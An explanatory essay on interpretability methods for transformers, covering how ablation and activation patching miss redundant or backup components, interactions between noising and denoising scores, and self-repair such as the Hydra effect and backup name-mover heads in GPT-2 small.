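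### Missed causes in neural networks

Mueller connects these philosophical problems to interpretability research. Researchers who ablate components one at a time and keep those that change the output are using the but-for test, so they should expect it to fail in the same kinds of cases as it does elsewhere.

The neurons in an MLP layer all act at once, and some probably have similar effects. Mueller imagines a neuron that detects geographical terms, another that detects political terms, and a later neuron that predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, both early neurons might be active, and either might be enough to drive the later one almost to its maximum. Ablating either one alone would then have little effect, so a researcher might discard both as irrelevant. More varied questions could reveal the effect of each, because some would activate only one.

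Mueller cites evidence that redundancy is common in trained networks, including that engineers can remove much of a model without losing much performance. This doesn't establish redundancy, because the removed parts may do very little. Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects usually add, so each makes a measurable contribution that a search can find.

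Mueller writes that in cases of preemption, simple ablation finds the primary component and misses its backup. This is right if the backup compensates for only part of the loss, but if it compensates fully, ablating the primary component doesn't change the output and the test misses both components.

Mueller objects to accepting a few missed components in exchange for a fast search, because the omissions may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will systematically overlook the more redundant kinds. Measuring effects on a continuous scale doesn't solve this, because researchers usually then choose a threshold and drop every component below it.

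Mueller's other problem is that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker survived by ducking, and ducked because of the boulder. Yet the boulder didn't save the hiker's life, since without it the hiker would have been in no danger. The boulder affects the hiker's survival by two routes that cancel, like X and Z above. If we hold the hiker upright, the boulder is fatal, so on Woodward's definition it is a direct cause of whether the hiker lives.

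Mueller cites conditions from Halpern under which, if B depends on A and C depends on B, C also depends on A. One set requires that A can bring about every possible value of B, and that every causal path from A to C goes through B. The hiker example breaks the second requirement, because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly. Mueller thinks neurons and attention heads will rarely meet either requirement, since many other components influence B and many paths go around it. All paths may go through the whole residual stream after a layer, but it is too large and mixed to interpret easily. By default, a researcher who finds that A affects B and B affects the output shouldn't assume that A affects the output.

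Mueller's case study is about Pythia 70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had looked for the circuit that continues a numbered list, so that "4" follows items 1, 2 and 3. The circuit's components were *features*, patterns of activity that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, had learned to pick out. They found two mechanisms, one that copies earlier parts of the list and another that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism depended on a feature in layer 3, but no earlier feature in the circuit fed into it. The search had kept only features with a large enough effect on the model's final answer.

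Mueller repeated the search, but measured the effect on the layer 3 feature instead of the answer, and found a chain of earlier features. The first layer's features detect particular numbers, the next layer's detect runs of numbers in any order, and later ones detect increasing runs. A parallel chain goes from commas in general to commas within lists of numbers. The layer 3 feature therefore seems to respond mainly to numerical sequences. Mueller also found features that are active inside citations, which may reflect only the texts used.

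This is a single example, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. The number detectors may also have a small effect on the answer, since the search would have omitted them if their effect was below the threshold. But the example shows that a search based only on the final answer can leave out most of the explanation of how a model computes something.

Mueller recommends keeping some components that affect only other components, and treating each link in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects. To keep the circuit from growing too large, researchers should use varied data and check their findings on separate examples that differ in controlled ways. They should also test each component in both directions, although this would still miss the case of the three heads where any two are enough.

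Mueller thinks nothing can fully replace intervening on several components at once in such cases. Testing every combination is impossible, so Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set of components step by step. Mueller also proposes building small networks with known redundancies and backups, so that researchers can check whether a method finds these before trusting it on a language model.

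## How much a component's measured effect depends on the rest of the network

Testing a component in both directions, as Mueller recommends, gives two measurements of its effect. If effects in the network were additive, the two would be equal. In June 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that the gap between them is exactly the interaction between the component and the rest of the network. For one important head in GPT-2 small, the gap is nearly eight times the effect researchers would usually report. Other researchers have found effects in language models that add up almost perfectly, but the two sets of results conflict less than they first seem to.

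### Four runs of one network

To patch an attention head, a researcher first runs the network on the clean input, which gives a score y11, and on the corrupted input, which gives y00. Denoising the head gives y10, the score when the network runs on the corrupted input but the head has its output from the clean run. Noising the head gives y01, the score when the network runs on the clean input but the head has its output from the corrupted run.

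"Everything else" here means whatever reaches later layers without going through the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the head's *bypass*. Every head has one, because the residual stream also carries the outputs of earlier layers and of other heads in the same layer. Components in later layers respond to whatever mixture of clean and corrupted values they receive, and are not part of the bypass.

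The two measurements are

denoising effect = y10 − y00,

noising effect = y11 − y01,

and subtracting the first from the second gives

y11 − y10 − y01 + y00.

This is the same cross-difference as for fertiliser and water, with the component as the first variable and its bypass as the second. The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. Statisticians who study how causes act through intermediate steps call the denoising effect the *pure indirect effect* and the noising effect the *natural indirect effect*, although some use "natural indirect effect" for the denoising effect. The full change from corrupted to clean is the sum of the component's effect alone (y10 − y00), the bypass's effect alone (y01 − y00) and the interaction.

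This is only arithmetic on four scores, so it holds however the network works, but it requires a real corrupted input. If a researcher ablates a head by replacing its output with its average over many prompts, no single prompt produces that value, so there is no corrupted run to supply y00.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all four scores for every head in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, using 1,000 pairs of sentences. Head L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) is one of the three name movers. Its clean output raised the score of the corrupted run by 2.575 on average (denoising), but its corrupted output lowered the score of the clean run by only 0.294 (noising). The interaction is therefore 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. A researcher who used only noising, the default method, would have measured about a ninth of the effect found by denoising. Other heads may make up for most of the loss, but the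 four scores don't show which parts of the network are responsible.

They describe the interaction as inflating or deflating the noising score, a convention that suggests the denoising score is the true one. Each score correctly measures what the head does in one setting, so one could just as well treat the denoising score as the distorted one. They conclude that researchers should measure and report the interaction rather than try to eliminate it.

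### AND and OR in four runs

The earlier AND and OR rules fit this scheme. Suppose the bypass of component A is one other component, B, and the score is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The last row of the table shows an additive case in which each component contributes half.

| Rule | y11 | y10 | y01 | y00 | Denoising A | Noising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
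| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Additive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that each direction of patching misses one kind of component. Whether a given direction misses a component therefore depends on the sign of its interaction with other components. They suggest that AND structures arise in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when heads do the same job in parallel.

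Real bypasses contain many components. A head might be redundant with some and depend on others, and the two kinds of interaction could cancel. An interaction near zero is therefore good evidence that the noising and denoising scores agree, but weaker evidence that the head works independently of every other component.

### Two rankings of the same heads

Researchers mostly use patching scores to rank components, so it matters whether the two directions give the same ranking. On the indirect object task, they often don't. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results include these six heads, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

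| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | 0.294 (12th) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −0.473 (142nd) | −1.558 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3rd) | 0.378 (10th) | −0.443 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.214 (1st) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.082 (2nd) | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63rd) | 0.544 (5th) | +0.544 |

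(A duplicate-token head attends to an earlier copy of the current token, and an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy. Both help the model notice that "John" has appeared before.)

L8H6 ranks as the most important head in the model under noising, but near the bottom under denoising. L9H6 ranks high under denoising, but noising places it among the three most harmful heads, even though its function is to copy the correct name.

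This is largely because the corrupted sentence contains three unrelated names and mentions neither Mary nor John. A name mover's clean output carries the name "Mary", so it raises Mary's score even in the corrupted run. The clean output of L5H5 or L3H0 carries only the information that a name was repeated, which L8H6 uses to steer later attention away from that name. Since "Mary" isn't in the corrupted sentence, later heads can't copy it from there, however well the earlier heads direct them.

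Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit. Noising puts all nine of the heads that detect repetition or support its detection in the top 26, but it ranks L9H6 and several backup heads lower. Denoising puts only one of those nine in the top 26. The order could also differ for a single sentence, because for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across sentence pairs is larger than the average effect.

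### Distance and curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also worked out what determines the size of the interaction. Let δM be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and the clean input, and δB the change in its bypass. Both are long lists of numbers, one for each entry of the residual stream. If the score is a smooth function of the stream, then

interaction = δMᵀ H̄ δB,

where H̄ is a table of the score's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, so the interaction depends on how far the component moves, how far its bypass moves, and how curved the later layers are in between. The result applies to standard transformers because the operations in their later layers are smooth.

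Suppose the stream is a single number, to which a component contributes m and its bypass contributes b, and the later layers square the sum. The second derivative of a square is 2 everywhere, so the interaction is 2 × δM × δB. If the clean input moves m from 1 to 3 and b from 0 to 4, the four scores are y11 = 49, y10 = 9, y01 = 25 and y00 = 1. The denoising effect is 8, the noising effect is 24 and the interaction is 16. If both changes are a tenth as large, so that m moves from 1 to 1.2 and b from 0 to 0.4, the denoising effect is 0.44, the noising effect is 0.60 and the interaction is 0.16. The interaction shrinks faster than either effect as the two inputs become more alike, so the noising effect falls from three times the denoising effect to about 1.4 times.

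The interaction disappears if the component or its bypass doesn't change, or if the later layers respond additively to the two changes.

To test the role of distance, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads' outputs from their clean to their corrupted values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, becoming more negative for L9H9 and more positive for L8H6. The formula predicts this when the bypass change is fixed and the curvature doesn't vary much along the way. Distance sets only an upper limit on the interaction, so two inputs can be far apart and produce none if the later layers are flat in the relevant directions.

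The table shows, for each task, the rank correlation between the noising and denoising scores of all heads in GPT-2 small. A correlation of 1 means that both scores rank the heads in the same order.

| Task | Change between the two inputs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One gendered word | 0.603 |
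| Greater-than | The start year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In the greater-than task, a model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should add two digits above 32. On the two tasks at the bottom of the table, the correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

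Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that agreement depends on how similar the two prompts are. That fits the two versions of the indirect object task. But the number of changed words is a poor guide, because the agreement, gender and greater-than tasks all change just one word or number. The formula concerns distances between internal values, which a researcher can't judge by reading the prompts.

A rank correlation treats every change in rank alike, even among heads that do almost nothing. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads and GPT-2 XL has 1,200, so a large group of such heads in random order could help make the correlations low. This can't explain the results for L9H6 and L8H6, which have large effects in one direction but not the other.

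Using similar prompts can reduce interactions partly by leaving some of the mechanism untested. When the two names swap places, both sentences still contain a repeated name, so patching the heads that detect repetition has little effect in either direction. Noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second with unrelated names.

### Adding up several components

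After ranking single components, researchers usually ablate groups of them. The damage from noising a group equals the sum of the single noising effects plus an interaction term for every pair and every larger subset of the group. This is the expansion for several variables given earlier, starting from the intact network.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these extra terms *cross-component interactions*, and their sign is the opposite of what the single-component version would suggest. When A and B are redundant (OR), the interaction between A and its bypass is −1, as in the table above. But removing either component alone does no damage and removing both does 1 unit, so the cross-component term is +1. Under AND, removing either one does 1 unit of damage and so does removing both, so the term is −1. The single-component interaction compares the effects of restoring components, while the cross-component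 term compares the effects of removing them, so a reported "negative interaction" is ambiguous unless the researcher says which one it is.

The greater-than task has both kinds of interaction. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. That is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so the two layers partly overlap. Ablating the MLP in layer 0 together with any one of the next three lowered the score by 0.29 to 0.39 less than the sum, as expected if those three rely on its output.

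Even with the right convention, the sign of a cross-component term can mislead. Ablating L8H6 roughly halves the effects of two other heads. The contribution of the induction head L5H5 falls from 1.08 to about 0.58, and the negative effect of L10H7, one of the heads that make the correct answer less likely, shrinks from 1.25 to 0.62. L8H6's cross-component terms with these heads, −0.50 for L5H5 and +0.63 for L10H7, differ in sign only because L5H5 makes the correct answer more likely while L10H7 makes it less likely. The simple rules would still label the first pair AND and the second OR.

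The largest interaction term they report is the one described earlier between the 26-head circuit and the other 118 heads. It is about −2.5 in this convention, and single-head scores could not have predicted it, however precise they were. Patching every head did less damage than patching only the circuit in 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the interaction is not due to a few unusual sentences.

### Evidence that effects nearly add

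Heimersheim and Nanda think most patching effects are additive in logits, based on both experience and the transformer's design. The final logits are nearly a linear function of the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to the score but can't easily multiply it by 1.5.

The earliest large test supports them. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender bias in several versions of GPT-2. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (about the nurse) or "was screaming" (about the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and measured the relative change in the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities. Then they kept the original prompt and gave one attention head at a time the attention weights it had when the prompt said "he".

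When Vig and colleagues patched all the attention heads together, the effect differed from the sum of the single-head effects by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent. They also found that the total effect of changing the pronoun was close to the sum of a direct effect and an indirect effect through the heads. This is possible only if the two effects interact little, and they called the result surprising in a nonlinear model. They concluded that attention heads mostly work independently, but reported that some other components amplify one another.

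This is good evidence for that task, but changing one pronoun is a small change. In GPT-2 small it altered the ratio by only about 25 per cent, and effects should nearly add when changes are small. Comparing one sum with one joint effect can also miss interactions, since positive and negative ones among thousands of pairs of heads could cancel. The rank correlation of 0.603 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found on a gender-bias task is compatible with this result, because the heads' effects could be nearly additive even if the order of many minor heads changed.

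A second body of evidence comes from transformers built without training. Tracr converts short hand-written programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting models to check whether their methods can find a known circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction for every component in 129 of these transformers. In 99 of them, it was essentially zero throughout. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

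Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can therefore produce an interaction only if some operation combines that component's output with something else that differs between the inputs, for example by comparing two counts. Trained networks don't have to keep variables separate in this way. The compiled programs show that a transformer can compute many things without interactions, but they are weak evidence of how often trained networks do. A method can also do well on this benchmark without being tested on interactions.

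Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, took the 15 top-ranked neurons in the MLP layers of each of four trained models and ablated all 105 pairs. They measured how far the model's logits favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. For each pair, they divided the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the two single effects by the joint effect.

In Qwen3-4B, the average gap was about 2 per cent for pairs with a measurable effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 6 per cent for pairs in the same layer and 26 per cent for pairs in different layers. In the other two models, the single effects were too small to distinguish from noise, so the test was inconclusive.

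Liu and colleagues argue that the effects of two neurons in the same layer must add exactly, because both neurons read the same input and neither can alter the other's activity. Their contributions to the residual stream do add exactly, but later layers can combine those contributions nonlinearly. The Llama test gave little opportunity for this because seven of the 15 neurons were in the last layer, which is followed only by a normalisation step and the conversion to logits.

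Liu and colleagues then looked more closely at pairs of neurons from different layers, 184 in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. For each of 16 prompts, they added up the pairs' interactions and compared the total with the error left by treating the neurons separately. The correlation was only 0.20 in Llama and 0.18 in Qwen. They concluded that the interactions were noisy and did not form a consistent correction, so they kept their additive ranking.

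Keeping the ranking was reasonable for their purpose, but the test is weak because, with 16 prompts, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The 2 per cent figure for Qwen3-4B also covers only pairs in which at least one neuron had a measurable effect alone. This filter would have removed perfectly redundant pairs, in which neither neuron has such an effect, and those are the pairs a sceptic would most want to see.

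### When interactions are likely to be large

The distance between inputs probably accounts for part of the disagreement. The best evidence comes from two results for the indirect object task, which use the same model and differ only in the corrupted sentence. The rank correlation is 0.919 when the names swap places and 0.509 when all the names are new. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain Vig and colleagues' results in the same way.

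The size and position of the component may matter too. A single neuron usually changes the residual stream much less than a whole head does, and the neurons Liu and colleagues studied were mostly near the end of the network, where few nonlinear operations remain. Position can't be the whole explanation, because L9H9 is also late in the network, in the tenth of twelve layers, and has the largest interaction of any head in the circuit.

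How strongly components appear to interact probably also depends on which ones a researcher combines. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated GPT-2 small's three name movers together with their eight backup heads, and the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. Groups of heads with such closely related functions may be a small minority of all possible groups. If so, a researcher who samples heads at random could find that their effects are nearly additive, even in a network where related heads interact strongly.

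The separate effects of related heads can also add up to more than their joint effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines how models get better at predicting a block of random tokens the second time it appears. Ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of that improvement, depending on the model. In the four models where ablating those five heads alone mattered, the effect of ablating them plus the effect of ablating the rest of a larger group came to well over the effect of ablating the whole group together. Some of this excess may be a ceiling effect, because an ablation can hardly remove more than all of the improvement. If ablating either of two groups removes 60 per cent of it, the groups will seem to interact even if they are otherwise unrelated.

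Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, tried to sort the connections inside a circuit by type. They searched for circuits of equal size with noising and with denoising, then classed connections found only by noising as AND, only by denoising as OR, and by both as additive. To check this in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection did very little damage. Removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one.

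The additive groups contributed far more to the output than the AND or OR groups, which supports Heimersheim and Nanda. The OR groups almost always joined heads with the same function, and the AND groups usually joined heads with different functions. But the number of connections of each type depended heavily on the search method. Chen and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of all three with one method and many more additive ones with another. Their scheme also has no category for components that help in one setting and hurt in another, as the 118 heads outside the indirect object circuit do.

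A plausible way to reconcile these results is that additive effects make up most of what a trained network does on a given task, while strong interactions occur mainly among components with related functions and between inputs that differ a lot. Researchers looking for a circuit select related components, so a low average interaction across the whole network is only weak evidence that the components they study interact little. A direct test would measure interactions as a share of the joint effect in one model on one task, comparing related with random pairs of components, early with late layers, and similar with dissimilar inputs. It would also have to include pairs in which neither component has an effect alone.

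## Whether networks compensate for what is removed

If two components are redundant, removing either one alone shows no effect. Biologists encountered this problem long before researchers began ablating attention heads. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and in ordinary laboratory conditions it can lose any one of about 5,000 of them and still grow.

Costanzo and colleagues (2016), in *A Global Genetic Interaction Network Maps a Wiring Diagram of Cellular Function*, tested how yeast grows with two mutations at once. They built more than 23 million double mutants, using weakened versions of the genes that yeast can't live without. They estimated each double mutant's growth rate from the size of its colony and compared it with the product of the two single mutants' growth rates.

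About 550,000 double mutants grew worse than predicted and about 350,000 grew better, together about 4 per cent of the total. In the most extreme cases, two mutations that each do little harm alone kill the cell when combined. The double mutants that grew worse tended to have mutations in genes with related functions, much as the OR connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small joined heads with the same function.

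When a cell survives the loss of one gene, another gene may have carried on exactly as before, which is passive redundancy, or it may have become more active because the first was lost. Measuring colony size doesn't show which of these happened.

Researchers can test whether a neural network compensates for an ablation by freezing a suspected backup component at the output it had in the intact model. If performance is worse than with the ablation alone, the component's response had been making up for part of the damage. Under passive redundancy, the component's output doesn't change after the ablation, so freezing it has no effect.

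### How the backup heads came to light

Wang and colleagues came across the backup heads while checking whether their circuit for the indirect object task was complete. Each type of head in the circuit had several copies, so they ablated all three name movers at once to check for more. To their surprise, the score fell by only 5 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then looked for other heads that affected the logits directly. A component's *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds to an answer's logit, with every other component's output held fixed. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates it and lets the later components respond. They took the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the ablation and called them backup name movers. More generally, a *backup component* contributes little while another component works, and more once that component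 is removed.

Only four of the eight backup name movers behave much like name movers. Two others copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to John, the wrong answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also point out that the count of eight depends on a 2 per cent cut-off, which Wang and colleagues themselves described as arbitrary.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from *dropout*, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. A network trained this way has to work with parts missing, so it might well learn to keep backups.

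### Cutting out whole layers

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt they ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output at the last token with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's preferred answer. For most prompts and layers, the layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

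To find out why, they measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In their examples, one later attention layer added much more to the answer's logit than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Several late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

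For ablations in the middle of the network, the two changes together offset about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit. So if a layer added 1 to the logit directly, ablating it lowered the logit by only about 0.3. The relationship between a layer's direct effect and the later response was closest for attention layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92 per cent of the variance. On average, the later layers didn't fully restore the logit, so ablation could still measure an effect that was partly hidden.

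The two changes differ in whether another component replaces some of what was lost. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit, and a later attention layer adds 0.4 only when the first is ablated. Ablating the first layer then lowers the logit by 0.6, because the later layer makes up the other 0.4. Now suppose instead that a later MLP layer always subtracts 40 per cent of whatever the attention layer adds. Ablating the attention layer again lowers the logit by 0.6, but this time nothing replaces its contribution, and the MLP layer simply has nothing left to subtract. In both cases the direct effect is 1 and the total effect is 0.6.

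McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of compensation, in proportions that depended on the depth of the ablated layer. When they ablated early layers, later attention layers accounted for more of the response. When they ablated layer 23, where the match was closest, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers subtracting less.

### Single heads and normalisation

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads rather than whole layers. They tested several model families, using general text instead of factual prompts. They defined *self-repair* as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

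Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average across the 2 per cent of tokens where their direct effects were largest, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Later components made up for almost none of the loss on some tokens and for more than all of it on others, where the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect barely predicted how far the logit fell when the head was removed. Because self-repair varies this much, a researcher can't correct for it by multiplying every ablation score by a fixed amount.

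Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layer comes after the heads. The only step left that could respond was normalisation. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. A head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes it larger, so ablating that head usually reduces the factor to a smaller value S′, and every remaining contribution then counts for more. The change in the correct token's logit is

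(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. More than half of the head's direct effect seems to have been repaired, although no other component's output changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation could account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. They trace another part to subtraction by the MLP layers. Only a small set of neurons performs this subtraction on any one prompt, and the set varies between prompts.

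The kind of ablation matters here because zeroing a head's output can shrink the stream more than replacing it with a realistic value. For one head in Pythia-160M, the factor fell on 91 per cent of the tokens tested when the head's output was replaced with values from other text, and on all of them when it was replaced with zeros.

### Correction in undamaged models

If later layers routinely subtract part of what earlier layers add, much of what looks like repair after a removal may be the absence of that subtraction. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found such corrections in undamaged models. They measured the cosine similarity between the changes that successive layers made to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Between neighbouring layers it averaged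 about −0.2. If both changes are the same size, each layer undoes about a fifth of what the previous layer added.

The pattern appeared in five of the seven model families they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma. In one model whose training they could follow, it was absent after 5 per cent of training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent, so the model learned it. Interventions on a layer's output showed that the next layer's correction grows roughly in proportion to that output. Ablating a layer would therefore remove the correction, and any resulting gain in the logit would count as self-repair under Rushing and Nanda's formula.

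Nobody yet knows how much of the reported self-repair this explains. A correction between neighbouring layers may have little to do with the logit of the correct answer, and the Hydra experiments used a model outside the seven families. It also explains the backup name movers poorly, because GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern.

### Comparing effects before and after a removal

Wang and colleagues found the backups only because they already knew which heads to remove together. Gong and colleagues generalized their method as *conditional co-ablation*. The researcher chooses a *primary set* of components, such as the three name movers. The procedure then ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set already ablated, and ranks the heads by how much larger their effect is the second time.

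The effect was measured as the variance of the change in logits across the whole vocabulary, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigned high probability. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Subtracting a head's effect in the intact model from its effect after the removal matters because a head that is always important will have a large effect in both cases.

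They also proved that the usual scores can't find a perfectly silent backup. Let q be 1 if the primary set is working and 0 if it isn't, let b be the same for a backup, and let n be the same for an irrelevant component. Suppose the outcome is

q + (1 − q)b,

which is another way to write the OR rule.

| Component ablated | Outcome with primary set working | Outcome with primary set removed |
|---|---|---|
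| None | 1 | 1 |
| Backup (b) | 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant component (n) | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, the backup and the irrelevant component look the same. Gradient methods, which estimate an ablation's effect from the slope of the outcome, can't distinguish them either, because the slope with respect to b is 1 − q, which is zero while the primary set is working. The two components can also have the same activity on every input. They differ only in the right-hand column. For each component, the change between the two columns equals the sum of all the interaction terms that link it to the primary set.

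This proof covers only a component's own activity, slope and single-ablation effect, so an intact model may still contain other clues about which components are backups. In GPT-2 small, the eight backups attend to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads, and they tend to be active on the same prompts as the name movers. Gong and colleagues found that either clue identifies the backups well.

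### How well the comparison finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested their ranking on the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not name movers. They scored it by *AUC*, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
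| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect between the two | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Applying the best gradient method in both states and taking the difference raised its AUC from 0.665 to 0.938.

The growth ranking has an AUC of 0.941, but its top eight heads include only four of the eight backups, and its top 20 include about six. The test also favours the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the same three name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of likely backups from the intact model alone, using attention patterns and direct effects. It contained five heads, three of them from the original eight. On this list, the growth ranking reached an AUC of 0.983, against 0.444 for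 single ablation.

The growth ranking depends on which heads the researcher removes, not just on how much damage the removal does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the score and overall change to the output. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of only about 0.40. The ranking also gets worse if the researcher includes wrong heads. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

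### Whether the backups really respond

The argument for compensation depends on how removal affects task performance. The next table shows how far the score falls from its value of 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the backups lowers performance by 0.30 when the name movers are working and by 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 when they aren't, so the interaction between the two groups is 0.72. The effects of removing random groups of the same size were roughly additive. Someone who looked only at the first two rows would have no reason to expect the third, since neither group seems to contain any redundancy.

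These figures would also fit passive redundancy, but the result of the freezing test does not. With the name movers ablated, Gong and colleagues froze the eight backups at their original outputs, and the score fell by a further 0.57, so the backups had been responding to the ablation. When Gong and colleagues instead scaled the name movers' outputs down gradually towards zero, the backups' outputs grew steadily, by 15 per cent in all.

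The eight backups account for only part of the compensation. In the intact model, the three name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the score, yet removing them lowers it by only 0.28. The backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The direct contribution of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16, so they offset slightly more of the loss than the backups do.

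Much of that gain probably comes from the two heads that normally make the correct answer less likely. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching one of them, L10H7, raises the score by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 once they have patched the name movers. Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work that partly explains the backup behaviour by *copy suppression*, in which a head lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers already predict. If the name movers no longer write "Mary", such a head has less to suppress. On this account, some of the recovery comes from weaker suppression, much as the MLP layers subtract less after an ablation, rather than from a spare component becoming active.

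Other freezing results support the same conclusion. Freezing the eight heads that rank highest on growth caused a drop of 0.90, more than freezing the known backups did. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient method caused a drop of 1.36, although none of them was a known backup. Wang and colleagues' list is a useful benchmark, but it clearly omits some of the heads that respond.

### Evidence from other tasks and models

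No other model has a list of known backups to test against, so Gong and colleagues used freezing to measure how much each head made up for a removal in GPT-2 small, testing four primary sets with three kinds of prompt each. The growth ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so growth is a weak guide to how much repair a given head does.

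They also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads, then ten more chosen by the growth ranking. In every model, this did more damage than removing the four plus ten random heads, by a factor of 1.9 to 22. The average factor was 6.7, or about 3.6 without the most extreme model.

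Random heads are a weak baseline. In three of the eight models, removing the next ten strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the heads chosen by the growth ranking. Removing the ten heads with the largest single effects also did more damage in three models, though not exactly the same three. The experiment shows that the procedure finds heads that matter in larger models once the primary set is gone. It is weaker evidence that those heads are backups, because some may have mattered before the primary set was removed.

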